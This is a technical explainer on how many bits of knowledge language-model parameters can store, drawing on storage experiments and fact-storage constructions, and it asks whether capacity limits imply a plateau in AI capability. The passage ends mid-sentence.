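# How much knowledge model weights can store, and whether AI capability gains will level off

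## Weights, bits and the argument for a ceiling

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it by running a very large amount of writing through it and adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, until the predictions improve. The largest models have more than a trillion weights. When a chatbot answers a question about a medieval battle without looking anything up, the answer comes from the weights, because the model cannot consult its training texts. Experiments have found that each weight can hold a few bits. The argument for a ceiling is that models must therefore stop improving once their weights are full. Whether that follows depends on much besides storage.

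### What training leaves in the weights

A parameter is one number. It starts out random, and training adjusts it billions of times by comparing the model's predictions with real text, according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* material. Weights are the parameters that set the strength of the connections between a network's nodes. A few parameters are not weights, but people who study capacity use the two words interchangeably.

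A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The model takes in a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm checks the probability given to the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it, repeating this for trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer (IEEE, *Large language models*).

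Facts and skills both end up in the weights because they help with prediction, though this procedure does not specify either. If a local history gives 1911 as the year a village football club began, a model whose weights link the club to 1911 will predict that sentence better than one whose weights do not. Likewise, a model will predict a page of worked sums better if its weights can carry out the sums. Later stages of training make the model follow instructions and reason at length, but they start from the weights that pretraining produced.

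### Bits of information and bits of precision

A bit is the amount of information needed to settle a fair choice between two options, such as the result of a coin toss. Two bits settle a fair choice among four options, and 10 bits settle one among 1,024, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, a fair choice among n options takes log₂ n bits. When the options are not equally likely, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so less likely outcomes carry more information. The average over all the outcomes, weighted by probability, is the entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948.

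Training measures error on the same scale. A model's error on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Developers usually use the natural logarithm, which changes only the unit. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 possible years, its error on the club's founding year is 10 bits. Once the weights store the year, the error drops to nearly zero, and the model has gained about 10 bits of information about its training text.

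Precision is a separate quantity that is also counted in bits. It is the number of binary digits a computer uses to store each weight. A 32-bit weight can take about four billion different values, a 16-bit weight 65,536, an 8-bit weight 256 and a 4-bit weight only 16. Higher precision takes more memory. A trillion weights fill four terabytes at 32 bits each, two at 16, one at 8 and half a terabyte at 4.

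Precision also sets an upper limit on information, since a 4-bit weight cannot hold more than 4 bits. But a weight can hold much less than its size allows, just as a file containing the letter "a" a million times takes up a million bytes but can be fully described in a few words. Each weight began as a random number, and some of its digits are left over from that start and unrelated to the training text. Other digits could change without altering any answer the model gives. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models can store 3.6 bits per parameter about their training data, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses a figure of about 2 bits from earlier work. So "a 4-bit model" describes the space each weight takes up, while "3.6 bits per parameter" describes how much information about the training data the model can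 store in that space.

### Total and active parameters

Many of the largest models use only a small part of their weights at a time. In their design, called mixture of experts (MoE), a layer has several smaller blocks of weights, the experts, instead of one large block, and a router picks a few of them for each token (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). The name is slightly misleading, because an expert need not correspond to any subject a person would recognise.

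Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model of this kind, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them on any one token. Each layer has eight experts, and the router picks two of them for each token. The six idle experts account for the 34 billion unused parameters, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters across all the layers. The weights that every token uses total a little under 2 billion.

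The gap has widened a great deal since then. The Chinese company DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4 Pro, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active per token. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released with open weights in October 2026, has one trillion. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives its active count as 49 billion too. Going by those counts, the two models do about the same amount of arithmetic per token, but V4 Pro has 60% more weights in which to store knowledge.

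All of the weights have to be in memory whether or not the router picks them. *Tying the Loop*, a 2026 paper on sharing experts between layers, treats this as the design's main drawback. Storing weights at low precision reduces the memory needed. NVIDIA lists V4 Pro's experts at 4 bits per weight and its other parameters at 8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that compute depends on the number of active weights and stored knowledge on the total. If that is right, the total is what matters for storage, and a model can gain room for facts without becoming much slower to run.

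### Facts and procedures

The founding year of an obscure sports club cannot be derived from anything else a model has learned. Li defines an incompressible fact along these lines, as a link between an entity, an attribute and a value, where the value does not follow from other facts or from regularities in language. The year almost certainly falls between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 candidates, or roughly 9 bits. If clubs of this type were all founded within the same 64 years, knowing that period would reduce this to 6 bits. Those bits cannot be compressed further, and storing a second club's founding year takes as many again.

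Those bits store the fact but not the wording of any particular sentence. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowledge, which is information abstracted from the form in which the model saw it, from memorisation of a given passage. A model that can recite a club's whole web page uses far more than 9 bits to store it.

Long division is different because the weights can store a method instead of every answer. There are 810 million ways to divide a six-digit number by a three-digit one, so a table of the answers would be very large. The method fits in a paragraph and works just as well on numbers that nobody has divided before. The weights must hold the steps and the multiplication table, but the storage this takes stays the same however many divisions the model does, whereas the storage for founding years grows with every club. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives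 Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses "procedural knowledge" to mean material of this sort, such as documents that demonstrate how to reach a solution with a formula or code.

Some questions that seem to require a memorized fact can be answered by applying a rule. "What is the systematic name of element 119?" is one example. Chemists build such names from the digits of the atomic number, so 1, 1 and 9 become un, un and enn, and adding an ending gives ununennium. Li leaves questions like this out of a test meant to measure stored facts. Expertise combines facts with general methods. A doctor reasons from symptoms to a diagnosis by methods that carry over from patient to patient, and also has to know which drugs react badly with each other.

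Facts and procedures share a limited set of parameters. Li divides a model's parameters into a share for facts, a share for procedures and a share for language itself, meaning grammar, vocabulary and tone. Better training can shrink the shares for procedures and language, leaving more room for facts, but it cannot reduce the space the facts themselves take up.

### The argument for a ceiling

One can build an argument from these materials that AI progress has to level off. The version below is a reconstruction that combines claims usually made separately, and it is not any particular author's stated position.

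1. A parameter stores at most a few bits of information about the training data.
2. Facts that do not follow from other facts cannot take up less room than their information content.
3. Gains at the frontier, that is, in the most capable models of the day, depend on storing more.
4. Parameter counts cannot keep growing.
5. Nothing outside the weights can substitute for what the weights do not hold.

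Therefore gains in capability will level off.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that if a body of facts contains B bits and each weight holds at most c bits, a model needs at least B/c weights to store it. A billion founding years at 9 bits each come to 9 billion bits, which need at least 4.5 billion weights at 2 bits per weight, or 2.5 billion at 3.6. This doesn't block progress as long as developers can add weights, so the argument needs premise 4. Premise 3 extends the conclusion from facts to capability in general, and premise 5 rules out letting the model look things up instead.

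The problem is mostly in premise 3, where "storing" can mean two things, and either meaning leaves a gap in one of the premises. If it means storing facts, premise 2 applies in full, but it is far from obvious that a model gets better at proofs or programming by learning more founding years. If it means storing skills as well, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 2 no longer covers everything being stored, because skills can be compressed.

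Premise 5 is also much stronger than anything a storage limit implies. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scaling* for an upper bound on the knowledge a model can retain through pretraining alone, which is close to the first half of the argument. They take this limit as a reason to give models retrieval, a way to fetch documents while answering. Someone can therefore accept a ceiling on what the weights hold and still expect none on what the whole system can do.

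The premises need different kinds of evidence. Experiments test premise 1 by training models on data of known information content and measuring how much they retain. The bound in premise 2 is mathematical, but how closely real models approach it is an open question, which researchers can study by comparing old and new models of the same size on obscure facts. Premise 3 depends on whether small models can match large ones at reasoning, and on where recent gains have come from. Bengio and colleagues judge that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. Evidence on premise 4 includes the sizes of released models and the cost and supply of chips, memory, energy and text. The natural test of premise 5 is to give the same model a search tool, or more time to compute, and see how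 much its answers improve.

### Four things people call a plateau

"Level off" is vague, and people who say that AI has hit a plateau may have any of four situations in mind.

The most common apparent ceiling is a benchmark near its maximum. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and no model can score above 100%. Leading models already score over 90% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, so the curve of scores on it has to flatten even if the models keep improving. Li attributes this kind of saturation partly to the tasks, since a model that has learned the method solves every instance, and partly to popular test questions getting into training data. A saturated test can no longer measure improvement, but a harder one may show that the models are still getting better.

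A plateau can also mean that each tenfold increase in resources brings a smaller gain than the last, such as 10 points on a test, then 6, then 3. This is easy to confuse with the normal pattern, in which every tenfold increase in a model's size brings the same gain, say 10 points. Each extra point then requires a larger increase in size than the one before, but the next tenfold increase will still bring another 10 points.

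Progress per year may also slow while the return on each tenfold increase in computation stays the same. Bengio and colleagues report that the computation behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so if each one adds 10 points, the gain is 7 points a year. If computation only doubled every year, a tenfold increase would take more than three years, and the gain would fall to 3 points a year.

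Finally, progress could stop altogether, leaving capabilities roughly where they are. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and one of them is a version of this. The historical parallel for that scenario is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. In another scenario, progress only slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s.

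Taken literally, the five premises imply that capability gains will stop, since a fixed number of weights with a fixed capacity can hold only a fixed amount of knowledge. But premise 4 is easier to defend in a weaker form, in which parameter counts keep growing more slowly than before. That version implies only that yearly gains will slow.

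## How many bits a parameter can store

The first premise of the argument, that a weight holds at most a few bits about the training data, rests on laboratory measurements. Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a page of Wikipedia contains, so researchers generate training data at random, which lets them calculate its information content exactly. They then train models of various sizes on it and measure how much each one retains. Two extensive studies found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on facts about invented people, and about 3.6 when trained on random strings.

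### Twenty million invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024; published at ICLR 2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, treat a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthday" and a date. Their program invents people and gives each a pronoun and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Each time a person appears, the program describes them in six English sentences, choosing one of 50 templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentence order. The training data therefore repeats the same facts but almost never the same paragraph.

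Because the program draws the values at random, the information in a biography is a sum of logarithms. This is the sum for the largest collection, with 20 million people:

| Item | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 (12 months × 28 days × 200 years) | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Work city | 1 (the employer's headquarters) | 0 |
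| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Name | 160 million, of which 20 million are in use | 3.00 |
| Total | | 50.59 |

Three bits may look too cheap for a name, since writing down one name out of 160 million takes about 27. But the model does not have to keep the names in any order. It only has to know which names belong to the collection. With no knowledge of the collection, the best it could do is give all 160 million possible names an equal chance. After perfect training it spreads its probability over the 20 million real ones, so each has become eight times as likely, which is a gain of 3 bits. (This is an approximation that works best when the pool of names is much bigger than the collection. An exact count gives a little over 4 bits per name and changes the total by less than 3%.)

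At about 51 bits per person, information about 20 million people totals about a billion bits. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 500 million parameters to hold that much.

Real models make mistakes, so Allen-Zhu and Li need a formula that gives credit for partial knowledge. With all errors in bits, it is

R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name error) + (log₂ S₀ − value error)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the 160 million possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes and pronoun (its logarithm is 47.6) and P the number of parameters. The name error is the model's average error when it has to produce a person's name with nothing to go on, and the value error is its total error on that person's attributes once it has the name. A perfect model has a value error of zero and a name error of log₂ N, which gives back the 50.6 bits of the table. If a model's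 errors on the attributes add up to 10 bits a person, it gets credit for 37.6 of the 47.6. Only the tokens that carry the facts count. How well the model predicts the stock phrases around them makes no difference.

A counting argument explains why this formula measures bits in the weights. Suppose the weights can take W different settings. Each possible collection of biographies needs its own setting, because a model with the same weights would give the same answers for two different collections. So W must be at least the number of possible collections, and log₂ W, the total number of bits in the weights, must be at least the information in a collection. Allen-Zhu and Li's Theorem 3.2 extends this to models that have learned only some of the facts, by subtracting their errors as the formula does. The theorem holds on average over randomly drawn collections. It could not hold for a single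 fixed collection, because a programmer could write that collection into the model's code and need no weights.

The researchers trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people, showing each fact 1,000 times. The best models at every scale stored more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With only 100 exposures per fact, the figure fell to about 1 bit. A safer and perhaps more useful figure is 1.8 bits per parameter, because models almost perfectly learned every collection of facts no larger than that. At that rate, the 20 million people need about 560 million parameters.

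They also checked whether the models could use the facts they had stored. They fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further) on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is Anya's birthday?", and then asked it about the other half. The models answered nearly as accurately as they completed the original sentences, except right at the capacity limit, where accuracy was lower by a factor of about 1.2.

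The figure also depended little on what the facts were. In a more abstract collection, where people have numbered IDs instead of birthdays and employers, Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of attributes from 1 to 50 and the number of options for each piece of a value from 10 to 10,000. The peak stayed above 2 bits per parameter throughout. When they had another language model, LLaMA2, write 40 looser versions of each biography, the figure came out slightly below 2, probably because LLaMA2 added irrelevant details that took up capacity. A later instalment of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses the biography test to compare network designs, on the ground that the format of the knowledge matters little to capacity.

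### Network design and idle experts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Earlier work located factual knowledge mainly in the MLPs, so one might expect a model without them to store much less.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a transformer's design affected how fast it stored facts much more than how many it could store. Their main models follow GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, with two small changes. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models built like the newer LLaMA and Mistral reached almost the same capacity. So did GPT-2 models with smaller MLPs, and even models with no MLPs, which means that attention weights can store facts too. The differences were larger after only 100 exposures. The LLaMA and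 Mistral designs then stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2, which the researchers traced to their use of gated MLPs, a variant that is harder to train. Removing the MLPs reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

Mixture-of-experts models help test whether stored knowledge depends on total or active weights, since they don't use most of their weights on any one token. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each MLP with 32 small experts and let the router pick as few as one of them. Such a model uses 8.8% of its weights at a time, yet its capacity per total parameter fell by a factor of only 1.3, to roughly 1.5 bits. Dividing the same storage by the active weights alone would give about 17 bits each, more than a 16-bit number can hold, so the inactive experts must also store facts. This experiment directly supports the rule of thumb that stored knowledge depends on the total number of weights.

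Mixture-of-experts models usually do worse than dense models (those that use every weight on every token) with the same total number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that lack of storage is not the reason.

### Random strings

Morris and colleagues, the source of the 3.6-bit estimate, used material with no facts in it. The ICML conference took their paper as an oral presentation in 2026 under a slightly different title, *How much can language models memorize?*

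They define memorisation as compression. Any model that gives probabilities to text can also compress it, because arithmetic coding, a standard technique, turns a passage with probability p into a code about −log₂ p bits long, so more predictable passages get shorter codes.

A string of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, contains 704 bits of information, or 11 bits per token. No model can encode such strings in fewer than 704 bits on average unless its weights contain information about those strings. If a trained model encodes one of them in 100 bits, the other 604 must come from its weights. The model cannot save space by finding patterns, because there are none within or across the strings.

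The experimenter adds up the saved bits over all the training strings, then repeats the training with larger and larger sets. At first the total grows with the data, because the model can store everything. Eventually the total stops growing, even with more strings. This maximum is the model's capacity, and dividing it by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement with strings of this kind and found that the amount stored kept rising over long training. A model with 2.2 million parameters stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, each doubling of training added only 2 to 4%, so the limit may be a little above 4 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained each of their models for a million steps.

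The number format used in training has only a small effect on how much a parameter can store. Morris and colleagues found about 3.5 bits per parameter when they trained in 16-bit numbers and about 3.8 in 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision increased storage by only about 9%, which suggests that training makes very little use of the extra bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found nearly identical results with two different 16-bit formats.

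On ordinary text, storing and learning are harder to tell apart. A model may code a sentence about Paris in very few bits because it has stored that sentence, or because it has learned French geography from many others. Morris and colleagues define unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about a specific dataset, and generalisation as the information it holds about the process that produced the data. Suppose a model that predicts English well but was not trained on a certain passage codes it in 300 bits, and the trained model codes it in 220. Then 80 bits are unintended memorisation of that passage, and the rest of the compression comes from general knowledge of the language.

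When Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of text, the models memorised until they were full. Unintended memorisation then fell and the models began to generalise, which machine-learning researchers call grokking when it starts suddenly. This is probably because, once space runs out, storing a pattern that thousands of passages share is a better use of it than storing any single passage.

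These models kept learning after they filled up. This counts against the argument for a ceiling, which assumes that a full model cannot improve further.

The space per passage also shrinks quickly as the number of passages grows. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest that Morris and colleagues trained, would hold about 5.4 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Spread over a billion passages, that is about 5 bits each, far too few to recite a passage, though the model can still recite some passages in full by storing less about the others.

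### Why one test gives 2 bits and the other 3.6

A control experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li counts against the obvious explanation, that a usable fact takes up more room than a string the model can only recite. In one version of their biographies, each person has a single fixed paragraph, which the model sees 1,000 times. Models trained this way can complete the paragraph but can answer almost no questions about the person, even after fine-tuning. If usable facts took more room, these recited facts should have needed less space, and the measured capacity should have been higher. It was again about 2 bits per parameter, and slightly lower if anything.

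Precision does not explain the gap either. Both teams ran tests in 16-bit numbers, and there the figures were still about 2 and 3.5.

The English around the facts may take up space that the formula does not count. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, make it possible to check this by using facts without any English. Each fact is a triple of single tokens (a subject, a relation and an object), and the model has to give the object when it sees the other two. They also trained far longer, with up to 40,000 exposures for each fact, and searched much harder for good training settings. Their larger models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, counting every parameter. So neither the surrounding language nor short training can be the main cause of the lower figure.

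One remaining difference is the amount of content per cue. Most facts in the triples test are 5 to 14 bits long, and each has its own arbitrary cue, whereas a random string is 704 bits long and each of its tokens helps to cue the next. Transformers may store long strings more compactly than many short answers. None of these experiments varies the amount of content per cue while holding everything else fixed, so this is a guess.

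*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds a much lower constant of 0.78 bits per parameter. It applies the random-data test to random labels, using another family of small transformers in six widths.

| Study | What the models stored | Parameters trained | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1 million to 500 million | 2.0 to 2.3 at the peak |
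| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 500,000 to 1.5 billion in all their experiments | 3.5 (16-bit), 3.8 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | Up to about 320,000 | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | Six small widths | 0.78 |

Allen-Zhu and Li write that language models "can and only can" store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. That holds up well for the kind of facts they tested, but it is not a limit on what a weight can hold, because other transformers of similar size have stored nearly twice as much. The measurements run from just under 1 bit to about 4, and the first premise of the argument requires only that they agree on the order of magnitude.

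### Does storage grow in proportion to size?

All of this assumes that doubling a model's parameters doubles how much it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li's results fit that assumption across a 500-fold range of sizes. But Basareh and colleagues conclude that capacity grows exponentially with a transformer's width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. They looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could perfectly memorise a given set of fact triples. As the set grew from 45 facts to nearly 50,000, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If that held for language models, a slightly wider model could store far more.

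The embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, explains this. In these experiments every subject and object is its own token, so the table grows with the number of facts. The largest set has 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The narrowest model that learned it was 19 numbers wide and had 4,617 parameters outside the table. To store all the facts without the table, those parameters would have to hold about 150 bits each, which is impossible for 16-bit numbers. The table has about 316,000 parameters, 99% of the total. When Basareh and colleagues include it, the figure falls back to 2.18 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off.

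A language model cannot do this, because its vocabulary stays the same however many facts it learns. In an experiment closer to that situation, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and cut the number of tokens 48-fold by using fewer entities and more relations. The table could then hold much less, and the necessary width rose from 6 to 45. By their parameter formula, that is about 1.8 bits per parameter. Storage outside the table seems to follow the same rule as storage inside it.

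In their experiments, the models needed far more parameters when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had, so capacity figures from lightly tuned runs are probably too low. The models also needed fewer parameters to store related facts than unrelated ones, but only with fuller tuning. For example, if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling, and the well-tuned models used this to store the facts with a smaller width. That fits the second premise, which limits only facts that do not follow from others.

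A theoretical result suggests an even higher capacity. According to Basareh and colleagues, Kajitsuka and Sato proved in 2025 that a transformer can memorise N facts with close to the square root of N parameters. That would be about 32,000 parameters for a billion yes-or-no facts. If the facts are random, they contain a billion bits, so each parameter would have to hold about 32,000 bits. The theorem allows this, but computers do not store weights with that much precision. At a fixed precision, storage capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights.

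### Building a fact store by hand

The only absolute limit on how much a parameter can store is the number of bits used to represent it. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that models use at least a quarter of the available bits, since rounding a trained model to 8 bits per parameter doesn't reduce its capacity. Theorists have asked whether weights set by a formula, without training, can store as much.

If each of F facts has one of F possible answers, the set contains F log₂ F bits. A model that stores a fixed number of bits per parameter therefore needs at least a number of parameters proportional to F log F. For a million facts, this minimum is about 20 million bits, or 10 million parameters at 2 bits each. Reaching the minimum is hard, and an explicit construction by Nichani and colleagues in 2024 was guaranteed to work only with a parameter count larger by a factor of log¹¹ F.

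In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) closed that gap for some kinds of data by giving each answer a short code. The first part of their MLP maps each question to the code of its answer, and the second part expands the code into the full answer. The codes can be short because random projections, which turn long lists of numbers into shorter ones, keep different answers distinguishable as long as the code length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. Each fact then takes a number of parameters proportional to log F.

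A second construction shows more plainly where F log F comes from. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old model of memory named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. This model stores each fact by multiplying the list of numbers that represents the answer by features of the list that represents the question, then adding the product to a single weight matrix shared by all the facts.

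When a question comes in, the output is the right answer plus a small amount of every other answer, since the features of different questions overlap slightly. Garcia and colleagues show that the right answer leads its nearest rival by at least

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where d is the length of the lists, m is the number of features and C is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the square root is the interference from all the other facts. Recall works as long as the interference stays below the signal, so m × d has to exceed a fixed multiple of F log F. The MLP consists of three matrices with m × d entries each, so its size has to grow in the same way. This reaches the lower limit up to a constant factor, provided the lists for different questions and answers point in evenly spread directions. When they cluster, as they do in real language models, the construction pays a penalty.

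Training still stores the same facts in fewer parameters than these formulas do. Dugan and colleagues' formula needed about 20 times as many parameters as MLPs trained on the same facts by gradient descent, the usual method. When Dugan and colleagues also trained the two parts of their design by gradient descent, it needed about 4 times as many. The most compact formula of Garcia and colleagues needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP on its own, and at most 3 times as many inside a one-layer transformer.

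The comparison inside a transformer is fairer because the MLP's input there is never clean. Attention mixes in traces of the other words in the sentence. An MLP that scores the right answer only slightly above the next-best one is correct in isolation but fails inside the transformer. Dugan and colleagues found the same conflict as a trade-off between how many facts an MLP stores and how well a transformer can retrieve them. This may be one reason trained models fall so far short of the 8-bit ceiling, though neither paper tests that.

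Both constructions assume that parameters have unlimited precision. Garcia and colleagues calculate that with limited precision, their construction needs more bits in total, by another logarithmic factor. The mathematics therefore explains why the number of parameters grows as it does, but it doesn't determine the constant factor. None of these theorems rules out storing 5 bits in an 8-bit weight. Gradient descent has so far stored 2 to 4 bits per parameter in transformers, and a better training method could in principle store more.

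### From small models to trillion-parameter ones

The largest model in Allen-Zhu and Li's main tests had 500 million parameters. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 3,200 times as many. They kept their models small because training was expensive and they saw no need to go further. One of their bigger runs, with 10 million people and 1,000 exposures, took eight and a half days on 64 high-end chips.

There are decent reasons to expect the figure to hold for larger models. It stayed steady as model size grew 500-fold, and across different depths, widths and several network designs. The counting argument behind it also applies at any size.

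Tan and colleagues provide a partial check on models already trained on real text. They froze all the weights of two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and attached a LoRA adapter, a small set of new weights that modifies the frozen ones. The adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits of random data per new weight and were still improving when training stopped. An adapter that was much larger relative to its model, with about 197,000 weights on a frozen model of 2.2 million parameters, reached 3.4 bits per weight, 86% of the figure for the whole model when all its weights could change. An adapter on a network of random numbers did about as well as one on a trained network, once the researchers let it adjust the scale of the output. Adapter results are only indirect evidence of how much whole models can store, and nobody in this group of studies measured a model of frontier size.

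The largest models also fall outside the tested range in other ways. V4 Pro uses about 3% of its weights per token, while the sparsest model in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments used 8.8%, so the 1.3-fold loss could be larger for V4 Pro. The training data differ more. Capacity tests train a model on little besides the material to be stored, and every fact appears equally often. A frontier model has to learn languages, programming and much else with the same weights that store its facts, and many of those facts appear only a few times in its training text.

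Li combines the two main results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. With those cautions, this puts V4 Pro's ceiling at roughly 3.2 to 6.4 trillion bits. The 1.3-fold loss for idle experts would reduce the low end to about 2.5 trillion bits, enough to store the attributes of some 50 billion of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge. They believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they say contain at most 20.5 billion words. They estimated the word count carefully, but they do not test their judgement that those words contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word.

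Even so, a model's capacity is a poor guide to what it knows. Allen-Zhu and Li cite scores on a benchmark of world knowledge of 48.9% for LLaMA-7B, a real model of that size, and 63.6% for LLaMA-70B, which has ten times the parameters. If their estimate of the textbooks and Wikipedia is roughly right, LLaMA-7B could have stored most of the answers it got wrong.

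## From capacity to the facts a model learns

A model can store far fewer facts than its training text contains, even when it has room for more. One reason is that most facts appear rarely, among a great deal of text that contains nothing worth storing.

*NanoKnow* (2026) measures this gap in three sizes of nanochat, a small open language model. The models tried questions whose answers appear in nanochat's training text, first from memory and then with a relevant passage supplied. On Natural Questions, a standard question set, the passage raised accuracy 2.4-fold for the smallest model and 1.9-fold for the largest.

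### Exposures and junk

In the biography tests of *Physics of Language Models*, storage halved when each fact had 100 exposures instead of 1,000. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through the data can supply many. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that Wikipedia might contain the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, a million times. The founding year of a village football club might appear five times in the archive. Pretraining usually makes about one pass through its data, so a fact's exposures depend mostly on how often people have written it down.

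Useless text in the training data also reduces how many useful facts a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which one eighth of the tokens described people to be learned. The other seven eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared at most once. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so training took eight times as long as it would have without the other text. The models learned almost nothing about the people in the pool, yet their capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20.

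The table converts the reported losses into bits per parameter, taking 100 exposures without junk as 1 bit.

| Exposures per useful fact | Junk | Useful facts, bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 2 |
| 100 | None | 1 |
| 100 | 7/8 of tokens | 0.05 |
| 300 | 7/8 of tokens | 0.33 |
| 600 | 7/8 of tokens | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 7/8 of tokens | 0.77 |
| 100 | 7/8 of tokens, useful text labelled | 0.5 |
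| 300 | 7/8 of tokens, useful text labelled | 1 |

If these figures hold for a model with 7 billion parameters, its capacity falls from 14 billion bits to 350 million in the worst row. That is enough for about 7 million invented people instead of nearly 300 million.

Repetitive junk does not cause this damage. When seven eighths of the tokens described the same 1,000 people over and over, capacity for the useful facts did not change. Stating a million times who painted the Mona Lisa wastes computation but takes up little space in the weights. The harm comes from details that are never repeated, probably because each one shifts the weights slightly towards storing something useless and disturbs what they already store.

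For the labelled rows, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, which shrank the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. The models learned that the token marked good data without being told, because the text after it kept recurring. Developers could get a similar effect by starting each web page with its domain name, so that a model can learn that text after "wikipedia.org" is worth storing.

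The 20-fold loss is probably close to a worst case. The junk biographies have the same form as the useful ones, so a model can't tell them apart without a label. Spam and encyclopedia articles are easier to distinguish because they usually differ from the first line.

### Facts from a company register

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, ran an early test on real facts. Their main source was a table of 10 million companies with 22 fields each, such as founding date, legal representative and longitude. They trained models of 20 million to 500 million parameters to give the value when prompted with a company and a field. They defined a model's fact capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn with about 95% accuracy.

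Capacity rose linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters outside the embedding table also predicted the result for a model with 308 million. Longer training helped, but the gains levelled off at about 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Each fact was a single training example, so this means about 1,000 exposures per fact, which matches Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. When Lu and colleagues gave a model 10% more facts than its estimated maximum, it could not learn them all even in 3,000 epochs. With fewer than about 35 epochs, models could hardly learn any set of facts accurately.

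The team then extrapolated the trend to Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters, not counting the embedding table, to store all of it after 100 epochs of training. They concluded that storing all public facts in a normally trained model was almost implausible.

That estimate is rough, since it extends the line to a model more than 3,000 times larger than any they trained. It also implies inefficient storage, with a trillion parameters holding 15 billion facts, or about 67 parameters per fact. If a fact averages 20 bits, which is a guess, the model would store only 0.3 bits per parameter, compared with the 1 bit Allen-Zhu and Li found at 100 exposures. The strict accuracy threshold may explain part of the difference.

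A trillion parameters no longer seems excessive, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. The harder part is showing a model 15 billion facts 100 times each while it also learns everything else.

Other experiments by Lu and colleagues point to further reasons why models fall short of their capacity:

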